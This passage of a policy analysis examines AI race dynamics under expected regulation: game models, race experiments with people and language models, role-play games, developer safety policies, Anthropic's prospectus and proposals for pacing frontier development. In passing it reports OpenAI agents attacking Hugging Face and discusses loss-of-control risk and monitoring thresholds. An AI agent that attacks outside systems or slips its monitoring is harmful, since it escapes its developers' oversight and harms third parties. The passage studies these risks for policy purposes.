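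Taxes can't reliably achieve this. If the government charges the developer for harm after it happens, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases anyway. A tax based on expected harm would work only if the government could adjust it to the developer's beliefs, but the developer has a reason to feign pessimism to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a two-stage rule avoids the problem in their model. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise, it caps the number of users in a trial, then approves or withdraws the AI model based on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because the rule applies regardless of them.

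The proof assumes that the regulator can reverse a release. If it can't, the rule reduces to a single decision to allow or forbid. The model also has no rival, so it omits the developer's main worry, falling behind a competitor. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of such a trial, but that release took place in a race where each month of waiting reduced the company's lead. Even if every developer had to run trials of the same length, a rival could learn from the leader's trial and avoid some mistakes, because results are public in the model. Nobody has yet proved that the two-stage rule remains the best one under competition.

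Who gets access to a model first also matters. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares a public release with an early release to defenders against cyberattacks. It finds that welfare depends on the gap in capability between defenders and attackers rather than on how capable the newest model is. A trial with randomly chosen users would not create that gap.

### Restriction by a rival state

A developer could satisfy its own government and still face restrictions from another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state tried to gain unchallengeable power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Sabotage could escalate from covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs to physical strikes on data centres. If each state expects this, none has much reason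 to try for dominance.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would gain 100 from an unchallenged lead and lose 60 if a rival sabotaged its project. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of sabotage is below 100/160, or 62.5 percent. If the rival has an 80 percent chance of detecting the project and a 90 percent chance of then stopping it, the chance of sabotage is 72 percent and deterrence works. If the chance of detection falls to 60 percent, the chance of sabotage is 54 percent and the state goes ahead.

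Critics therefore ask whether a rival could detect such a project in time. A software breakthrough might leave no trace visible to satellites, and a developer could spread its training across many sites. Defenders of the argument reply that a serious attempt would need huge data centres, which intelligence services could watch or hack, and many employees, whom they could recruit. They say the services would need to learn only enough to make the attempt not worth the risk. But uncertain detection also produces false alarms, which might lead a rival to attack a project that posed no threat.

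The other main objection is that sabotage could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states can agree on which projects would provoke a response, begin with mild forms of sabotage, and build data centres away from cities. These steps would reduce the danger, but they conflict. Covert sabotage is less likely to provoke retaliation because the victim may not know who did it, but for the same reason it may not persuade the victim to stop. A state that expects sabotage can also hide and protect its data centres, which makes mild sabotage less effective and violent sabotage more tempting.

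The nuclear analogy is imperfect as well. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and users, whereas nuclear powers are less exposed to accidents with their own weapons. This gives a state a reason to be cautious even without a threat. The deterrence argument remains a conjecture about how governments would behave, because nobody has derived it from a model that includes imperfect detection, retaliation and the developers' own choices.

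### When a coming rule slows or hastens release

Expected regulation pushes developers in both directions, and the claims about it have different kinds of support.

| Mechanism | Effect on the developer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint lowers the chance of a law (Glazer and McMillan) | Slows it | Proved for a monopolist |
| Voluntary limits prevent a campaign (Maxwell and colleagues) | Slows it | Derived in a model, with evidence on pollution |
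| A large public makes a ban costly (Pollman and Barry) | Hastens growth | Inferred from cases |
| Unsafe work costs revenue if caught (Han and colleagues) | Slows it mainly in a long race | Derived for simple limiting cases, with simulations |
| Trials come before general release (Guerreiro and colleagues) | Slows it | Proved to be the best rule for one developer |
| Rivals sabotage a bid for dominance (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Slows it or drives it into secrecy | Conjecture |

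None of the models in the table includes a developer that can rush to release before a rule takes effect. An invented example suggests when a developer would rush. An AI system released today is worth 100 to the developer, including 5 earned in the first three months. Three more months of testing would raise the value to 110, but a rule may arrive at the end of that time and block the release of such systems.

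| Expected rule | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 110 |
| 50% chance, and models already on sale are exempt | 100 | 55 |
| 50% chance, and the rule also removes models already on sale | 52.5 | 55 |
| The same, but releasing now raises the chance to 60% | 43 | 55 |

If no rule is expected, the developer does the extra testing. If a rule would exempt existing models, the developer skips the testing, even if releasing the model makes the rule certain. The rule might then help the developer by keeping rivals out of the market. If existing models would not be exempt, testing first is slightly better, and clearly better if releasing the model makes the rule more likely. The size of the developer's lead also matters, because a rival that releases during the three months of testing could reduce the developer's payoff by more than the testing raises it.

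The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models came after their launch, so developers have a recent reason to doubt that launching early will protect them. But governments often exempt existing products from new rules because withdrawing them would disrupt customers. A regulator could keep such an exemption without setting off a rush to launch by limiting it to models that were on sale before it first proposed the rule. A developer could then gain by hurrying only if it guessed that a proposal was coming.

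## Experiments and simulation games

The models in the last two sections make assumptions about how competitors choose. In experiments and role-playing games, people or language models act as developers, and researchers record what they do.

### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. A safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so players didn't know when the race would end. It lasted nine rounds on average.

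Each round also pays a small income. The two companies share 4 points of revenue in proportion to their speed, and safe development costs 1 point. If both play safe, each gets 4/2 − 1 = 1. If only one plays unsafe, it gets 1.5/2.5 of the revenue, or 2.4 points, and the safe company gets 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. If both play unsafe, each gets 2.

| Player's choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
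| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A company that makes the unsafe choice earns 1.4 points more and gains half a step, whatever its rival does. Two unsafe companies also earn more than two safe ones, so a single round is not a dilemma.

At the end of the race, the company with the most steps wins 100 points, or 50 if the two tie. A winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner that played unsafe in six of nine rounds has a 40 percent chance of losing everything. The loser faces no setback and keeps its income from the rounds.

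The next table gives a player's expected total if each side makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 60 percent, a player who must choose between always playing safe and always playing unsafe does best by matching its rival, which makes the race a coordination problem. But players can also mix safe and unsafe rounds, and a little unsafe play is much more tempting than constant unsafe play. Against a rival that always plays safe, one unsafe round in nine is enough to finish half a step ahead. Even if the maximum risk is 90 percent, that one round adds only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and the player's expected score rises from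 59 points to about 99.

### What the players did

The analysis covers 338 people, who on average chose unsafe development in 58 percent of rounds after the first. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent behaved almost identically to those facing 60 percent, with both groups choosing unsafe development 56 percent of the time. Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would make players more careful. The players' attitudes to risk, which the experimenters measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict their choices.

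A third group, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, played unsafe 64 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that people respond to risk when the difference is large enough, because Domingos and Han added the group after seeing the first results and recruited the three groups at different times. South Africans made up 69 percent of this group and 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. In regressions that account for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

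The rival's last move was a much better predictor. A player's odds of playing unsafe more than doubled in the simpler regressions if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the title's finding about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each extra step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter in one regression, but the effect was not statistically significant in another. When the player had just played unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe choices than that falling behind makes them reckless.

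Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after the data did not support their original predictions, so another experiment should test those patterns. They also acknowledge that every participant had a rival and the same incentive to beat that rival. Without a group that developed alone, nobody can tell how much of the unsafe play was due to competition and how much to the higher income.

### Language models in the same race

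In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Four of the seven are small, cheap versions with "nano" or "Flash-Lite" in their names, although the title calls them frontier models. The table shows how often each model played unsafe in the first five rounds and which feature of the game best predicted its next choice.

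| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the companies |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| Humans | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

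The models differed widely in how they responded to risk, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and in almost none when it was 90 percent. Gemini-3-Flash went from 100 percent unsafe play to 54 percent. GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 percent at every level of risk. People barely reacted to the change from 60 to 90 percent, so a researcher who used Opus 5 in place of human players would greatly overestimate the effect of a heavier penalty.

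The models were also less varied than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while every Opus 5 game they analysed followed one of two, both starting with a safe choice on each side. A simulated industry of copies of one model would therefore leave out much of the variety among competitors. In a race, that variety may matter more than average behaviour, because one reckless company can put pressure on the rest.

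When Pham and colleagues told models that they were playing a risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one, the rate of unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results of such simulations may therefore depend more on how researchers describe the company than on the incentives in the game.

Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five companies, using only the two GPT models. As the number of companies rose, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent, so neither shows a steady trend. These races can't separate the effect of extra competitors from the falling reward for playing safe, because the companies share 4 points of revenue however many there are. Three safe companies each earn 4/3 − 1 = 0.33 points in a round, but five safe companies each lose 0.2.

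GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last in these larger races and 20 percent when it was leading. That fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk, but the pattern reversed when the model was told to be more risk-seeking. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in every position.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game, since a model can appear to follow a strategy without correctly tracking the state of the race. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always gave the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time.

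### Teams playing companies and governments

Neither race experiment includes a government. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, usually has two teams playing the US and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version of the game after 30 game events. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 later games. Three facilitators ran these games between September 2020 and July 2024, most of them with 8 to 12 players.

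In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep these choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The teams are working towards "radically transformative AI", the game's term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

The company teams almost always raced when research was public. They told governments how important safety was but often neglected it themselves, or tried to get governments to pay for it. Some signed treaties to slow down but continued the research in secret. In the few games with an agreement to slow or share development, at least one team usually broke it.

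Almost every time a team was ready to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitator offered it the choice to delay for safety. No team took it, even though many players already worked on AI risks or were training to do so. One reason may be that teams often reached this stage on the last turn, when a delay could no longer benefit them. Some games included a pause earlier in development, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these games often ended better. Pausing early is also better in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

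Governments usually intervened late, reacting to problems that AI had already caused, such as disinformation, while the companies moved on to more powerful systems. Governments that took strong action on safety early in the game sometimes shifted their attention to other goals. Towards the end, the Chinese government often nationalised its company, while the US government more often formed a partnership in which the company kept the final decision on deployment. US teams very rarely used the Defense Production Act, which can give the government control over a company's operations, apparently because the companies had become too influential by then.

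Companies could also bargain over government intervention. In quite a few games, US companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for resources or favourable policy. A developer in this position offers the government something to make restrictions less likely, whereas in the basic decision tree it only waits to find out whether it will be restricted.

The harshest intervention often came from the rival state. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI, as *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts in its argument about sabotage. Because the trailing side feared permanent domination as well as accidents, it attacked even when the leader had worked hard on safety.

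The facilitators strongly influenced these results. They helped design the game, ran it, decided which actions succeeded and wrote the paper. They built the game so that companies would pull ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so the governments' slowness is partly a result of the design. A US team that tried to nationalise a company also had to pass an extra check, which represented opposition in Congress or the courts. The June 2026 order on Anthropic shows that a real government can act faster than most of the simulated ones.

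The records are also incomplete, since the facilitators relied partly on memory and had completed a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games. They describe most patterns with words such as "often" instead of counting them, so the paper is more useful for showing what can happen than for estimating how likely it is.

### The missing test of backlash and racing

A brief search found no experiment that varies the chance or severity of regulation in an AI race, and none that tests backlash and racing together. The game Intelligence Rising includes both backlash and racing, but nobody ran matched sets of games with different risks of government action. In 2023, its designers added policies for governing advanced AI, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games that used them out of their analysis.

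The closest experiment is Domingos and Han's. A setback resembles a regulatory restriction in some ways, because unsafe choices make it more likely and it can take away everything the winner has gained. It also affects only the company in front, much as a rule with a capability threshold does at first. If the two are comparable, the fact that the 60 and 90 percent groups did not differ suggests that making an already serious threat more serious may not slow a race.

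That reading should not be given much weight. The instructions described a personal setback and never mentioned a government. Players saw their exact risk in every round, and the game had no official who could misjudge them, warn them first or escalate later. The setback also came only after the race ended, whereas a real restriction can stop a developer partway through and let its rival pass.

The game would be a better test if each unsafe choice raised the chance that a regulator halts development for a few rounds. In one group the halt would apply only to the player who caused it, and in another it would apply to both players. Based on the payoff tables in the opening section, the shared halt should deter players less. A third group would play without a rival, to show how much of the unsafe behaviour comes from competition.

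### From players to company boards

The stakes in the race experiment were tiny. Each point was worth 2 pence, so an unsafe choice earned less than 3 pence extra, and the prize for winning was £2. A setback cost the player a little over £2 at most and hurt nobody else. People may take risks with such sums that they would never take with a company, so the 58 percent rate of unsafe play is very weak evidence of how often a board would choose a dangerous release.

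The players also decided alone, with two minutes for each choice and no way to talk to their rival. A board can take advice, wait for test results and announce publicly what it will do if competitors hold back. These differences could make real companies more careful than the players. But boards also answer to investors, so nobody can say whether the game overstates or understates how careful companies would be overall.

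In such experiments, researchers can change one factor and hold the rest constant, which they cannot do with historical events. Domingos and Han ran 173 races under almost the same rules, and because they had registered their predictions in advance, readers can see which ones failed. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the public data and got nearly identical results. Outsiders can rarely check a company's account of its own decisions in this way.

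The tendency to copy a rival is the result most likely to apply to real AI developers, because people also copy each other's moves in many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A developer that takes a risk should therefore expect its rivals to become more willing to take risks too. The decision rule for a single developer accounts for the danger that a rival moves first but omits this effect.

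Players in role-playing games come up with options that a decision tree might omit, such as trading weapons work for lenient rules or continuing research in secret after signing a treaty. Before making a plan, a company or government could run such a game to find out how others might get around it. But the games are a poor guide to what companies will never do. None of the teams delayed deploying its most advanced AI, whereas Anthropic held back the general release of its Mythos-class models for about four months. Those models were far less powerful, though, than the AI at the end of the game.

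## What developers write, promise and lobby for

AI developers have also described in writing how they would respond to competitors. These documents concern real models and real money, unlike the choices in a two-pound game. But companies write them for particular audiences, such as customers, investors or Congress.

### Competitors in the safety policies

A safety policy ties the release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and promised not to release a model it judged too risky until it had sufficient safeguards. It has since loosened its commitments, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an early step. Anthropic had said it would define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs to test for, by the time it reached the third. When it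 released Claude Opus 4 at the third level in May 2025, it had published capability thresholds for the fourth but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further by dropping Anthropic's promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If leads are as short as Amodei estimates, Anthropic would seldom have a large enough lead for a pause.

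The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face, Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules, so these conditions may change.

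Google wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, a model reaches the most serious risk level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. It wouldn't reach that level if people could already cause the same catastrophe with other tools, including competitors' models.

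| Developer and version | What allows weaker limits | Can outsiders check the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A rival is close behind or ahead | Only partly, because they can't see unreleased models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system with weaker safeguards | Mostly, because the release is public |
| Google, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Partly, from published policies |
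| Meta, February 2025 | The same dangerous capability is already available | Mostly, by testing available models |

Suppose two developers each have a model that would help a novice build a weapon, and each has a policy like Meta's. Under those policies, neither can release its model first. If a third company releases such a model, the capability is no longer unique and the policies allow both developers to follow, so the least careful company effectively decides when all three can release. OpenAI has promised to stay stricter than its rival, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

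A conditional promise can still be better than an unconditional one. Few people would believe a company that promised to hold back while its rivals overtook it, and in the repeated version of the RAND game, caution lasts because each side would abandon it if the other did. But the threat to abandon caution only works if the rival knows about it and can still avoid it. These clauses describe how a developer may loosen its safeguards after a rival has acted, and don't offer the rival anything for holding back.

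The published policy may also not be the one with legal force. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, a California transparency law. He concludes that a developer will submit one document for the law and a different one "for real" if it has to.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) compares this with the filing of SpaceX, a rival developer, which devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors.

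US securities law gives a company reasons to take this list seriously. Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. That helps explain why Anthropic went beyond a general warning about governments. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on an earlier draft, shows that the company listed the government's actions against it in February and June and warned that similar ones could follow.

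The same law encourages companies to write defensively, because an unnecessary warning does them little harm while a missing one can lose them a lawsuit. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies stock listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling list of risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lawyers would list a serious danger 95 percent of the time and a trivial one 80 percent of the time. A reader who thought a danger equally likely to be serious or trivial should raise the chance that it is serious from 50 to only 54 percent after seeing it listed. A listed risk is therefore weak evidence of serious danger. A specific admission that makes the shares less attractive is stronger evidence, because a company has less reason to include it without cause.

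Anthropic told investors that it might face disproportionate or selective treatment because of its positions on AI safety. TuttoTech's *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) lists the consequences Anthropic named, including investigations, harsher enforcement than its competitors face, and worse treatment in public contracts and staff visas. These could affect which models it releases, where it operates and whether partners keep working with it. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and said it expected to continue.

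In terms of the decision rule, Anthropic told investors that its advocacy raises p, the chance of restriction, and that it would continue anyway. A company that cared only about avoiding restrictions on itself would keep quiet. Either Anthropic's managers value the policies for their own sake, or they expect the policies to help the company more than the hostility hurts it.

Anthropic also warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". Each developer therefore bears some of the risk that its competitors take, since it could face restrictions that it did not provoke.

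In the same draft document, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and that its models might advance too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. The company also wrote that it expects the market to reward safe systems (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*). Safety measures could both help and hurt its business, since customers may pay more for a safe model but still leave if a rival's is much better. Anthropic gave investors no estimate of how these effects compare.

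Zvi concludes from Anthropic's filing that its core business plan is to have AI automate the research that produces its next models, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. CBS News reports that Anthropic also warned that models could pass on flaws to their successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Zvi reads the filing as a refusal to pace development alone, except by letting in outside evaluators. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal company.

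If his reading is right, the prospectus is consistent with the company's lobbying. A developer that must automate its research to keep up and knows that this is dangerous would want a law that slows everyone's automation. Yet five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced its training delay and its 14-day waiting period without any commitment from rivals. A company has less reason to promise investors restraint than to practise it, because a promise lowers the share price at once and investors could sue if the company breaks it. The prospectus may therefore understate how much restraint Anthropic will show alone, though it may be accurate about restraint lasting more than a few weeks.

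### From transparency to a speed limit

The demand for a common rule came from employees as well as executives. Inc. Russia reports that 1,178 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. They asked the US government to support international work on mechanisms that could slow frontier development if that became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the letter, which was easier for employers to accept because the signatories didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

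In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explains that Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take and an early law might have created pointless duties while missing the real dangers. He thinks transparency alone is no longer enough. He proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or deter the deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks. He compares this to aviation, where an aircraft has to pass technical tests before it carries passengers.

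That plan applied mainly at deployment, but a developer can use a model internally long before selling it. By September Amodei had moved from proposing model testing to proposing slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he called for outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. According to Tom's Hardware, Trump called the concerns a "hoax", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia replied that labs unable to contain their experiments should be shut down.

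In his essay of 30 November, Amodei turned the idea into five principles for a federal law. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) sets them out:

- Developers would assess risks before they train a model and before they use it internally, as well as before they release it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
- A government agency or licensed organisation would test and audit models, and the regulator could ban a release that was too dangerous.
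- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, and the agency could extend the wait.
- A developer could not train or deploy models above a set capability without matching safeguards.

For the last principle, Amodei considered capping the computing power that companies devote to capability research but preferred to tie the limit to safeguards. He still opposed pausing AI development, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*, 2026).

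Zvi supports much of this list but doubts that it would bind a company that wanted to evade it. A determined developer could write a risk assessment that meets the formal requirements but reveals little. The major developers already test their models, so requiring tests changes nothing unless a bad result has consequences. He also reports that developers haven't given evaluators the same full access as employees, because companies have trade secrets to protect. These objections apply least to the waiting period. An evaluator with access to a company's computing records could check when the company first used a model for research, although the company might still dispute whether the model was "much stronger" than the last one.

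Other critics want more than pacing. Representative Greg Casar replied to the essay by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, that would permanently outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would remove the goal developers are racing toward, while the waiting period would only delay everyone in reaching it.

OpenAI reached similar conclusions, though less directly. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* notes that the same post listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals. In August, OpenAI's *pacing our model development* said the company aimed to keep its ability to understand, align and secure models ahead of their capabilities. On 6 September, three days after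 OpenAI began launching GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki argued that no developer had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI announced the same day that its researchers now got 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day they worked themselves. A company can hold both positions if it believes that slowing down alone would achieve nothing, though that belief is also convenient for a company that wants to keep building.

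### Pachocki's thresholds

On 22 November Pachocki proposed a limit that developers would agree not to cross until they could monitor their models better. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he said understanding and monitoring must first reach "a certain concrete milestone". He didn't name the limit or a starting date.

The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Let L, the loss, be the average of −ln(the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next). Then

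**perplexity = e^L**

A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones, and he doesn't propose that range as the limit. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as the formula does, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.0. At 2.0, the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

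Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, so a developer can predict when it will reach a threshold, whereas a test of dangerous skills may show nothing until a model suddenly passes. But Pachocki acknowledges that different developers measure perplexity on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity also misses improvements made after the first stage of training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. If the limit were a loss of 0.70, a developer could stop at 0.71 and put all its effort into that later stage. He therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

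Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted the idea in their statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits, which would change over time, on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they want common standards so that developers who put safety first do not suffer for it in the market. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI also decided to publish its perplexity over time, although competitors could learn from it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep to a joint pace only if each sees the other's progress quickly enough, so publishing is useful mainly if other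 companies do it too.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's statement doesn't specify where the first limit should lie, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Outsiders also can't check figures that OpenAI calculates from its private code. An independent body could partly solve this problem by running every model on the same secret text and adjusting for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

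*Coordinated pausing*, an earlier paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer stop work only after tests have found a dangerous capability, and that other developers then pause related work too. Pachocki's limit would apply before anyone had found a specific danger. This suits risks that tests may miss, but makes it harder to convince a sceptical company that stopping is necessary.

| Proposal | What triggers the limit | Who enforces it |
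|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Developers, an auditor or a regulator, depending on the version |
| Amodei, June | A model poses unacceptable risk in one of four areas | The US government |
| Employees' letter, July | A future need to slow down | Governments, through mechanisms still to be developed |
| Amodei, November | A large gain in capability, or safeguards that don't match it | An agency under federal law |
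| Altman and Brockman | A model reaches a threshold before monitoring is good enough | Not specified |

A capability limit and a waiting period affect competition differently. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when it reaches a limit that no developer can cross for another six months. Its rival reaches the limit three months later, and both have to wait until it lifts, so the lead disappears. If developers instead have to wait 90 days after each new model, the rival has to wait just as long once its own model is ready, so the leader stays three months ahead. A developer that expects to lead should therefore prefer the waiting period, and one that expects to follow should prefer the limit.

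### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It is much weaker than any of the proposals for a common rule. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal safety controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

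The accord doesn't limit anyone's speed, which is why all three developers in Gan's model still race after signing it. It might still give an auditor evidence that would be useful under a later law. But if legislators conclude that the companies are already supervising themselves, the accord might also weaken support for such a law, as voluntary measures can in Maxwell and colleagues' model. That loss of support would give a company that fears binding rules a reason to sign.

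### Money and bills

Developers and their backers also try to use elections to change how likely restrictions are. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a political group called Leading the Future had launched with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. The group favours light, uniform national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. After backing Leading the Future, Brockman also signed a call for limits on superintelligence, which shows how hard it is to infer a person's position from one kind of evidence. He may have changed his mind, or he may want strict limits on future systems and light rules for present ones.

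These sums are small compared with what the companies have at stake. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zvi, so $20 million is less than three hours of revenue. If a restriction would cost a company $2 billion, a $20 million donation pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the restriction by one percentage point. Anthropic's donation went to a group that wants more regulation, so the company was paying to make an industry-wide restriction more likely. It was also making a restriction aimed at itself more likely, according to its prospectus.

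Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* reports that Elon Musk, who controls xAI, spent more than $276 million to help Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race, but the Democrats won the state by 11 points, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Neither source shows that Musk spent the money because of AI, so the case is weak evidence about AI lobbying. By August, candidates of both parties had spent more than $35 million on advertisements opposing data centres. A memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned that if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio lost his seat over the issue, politicians elsewhere would refuse to be associated with the next data centre. Even without a law about AI models, such a backlash can restrict developers by making it harder to build the computing power they need.

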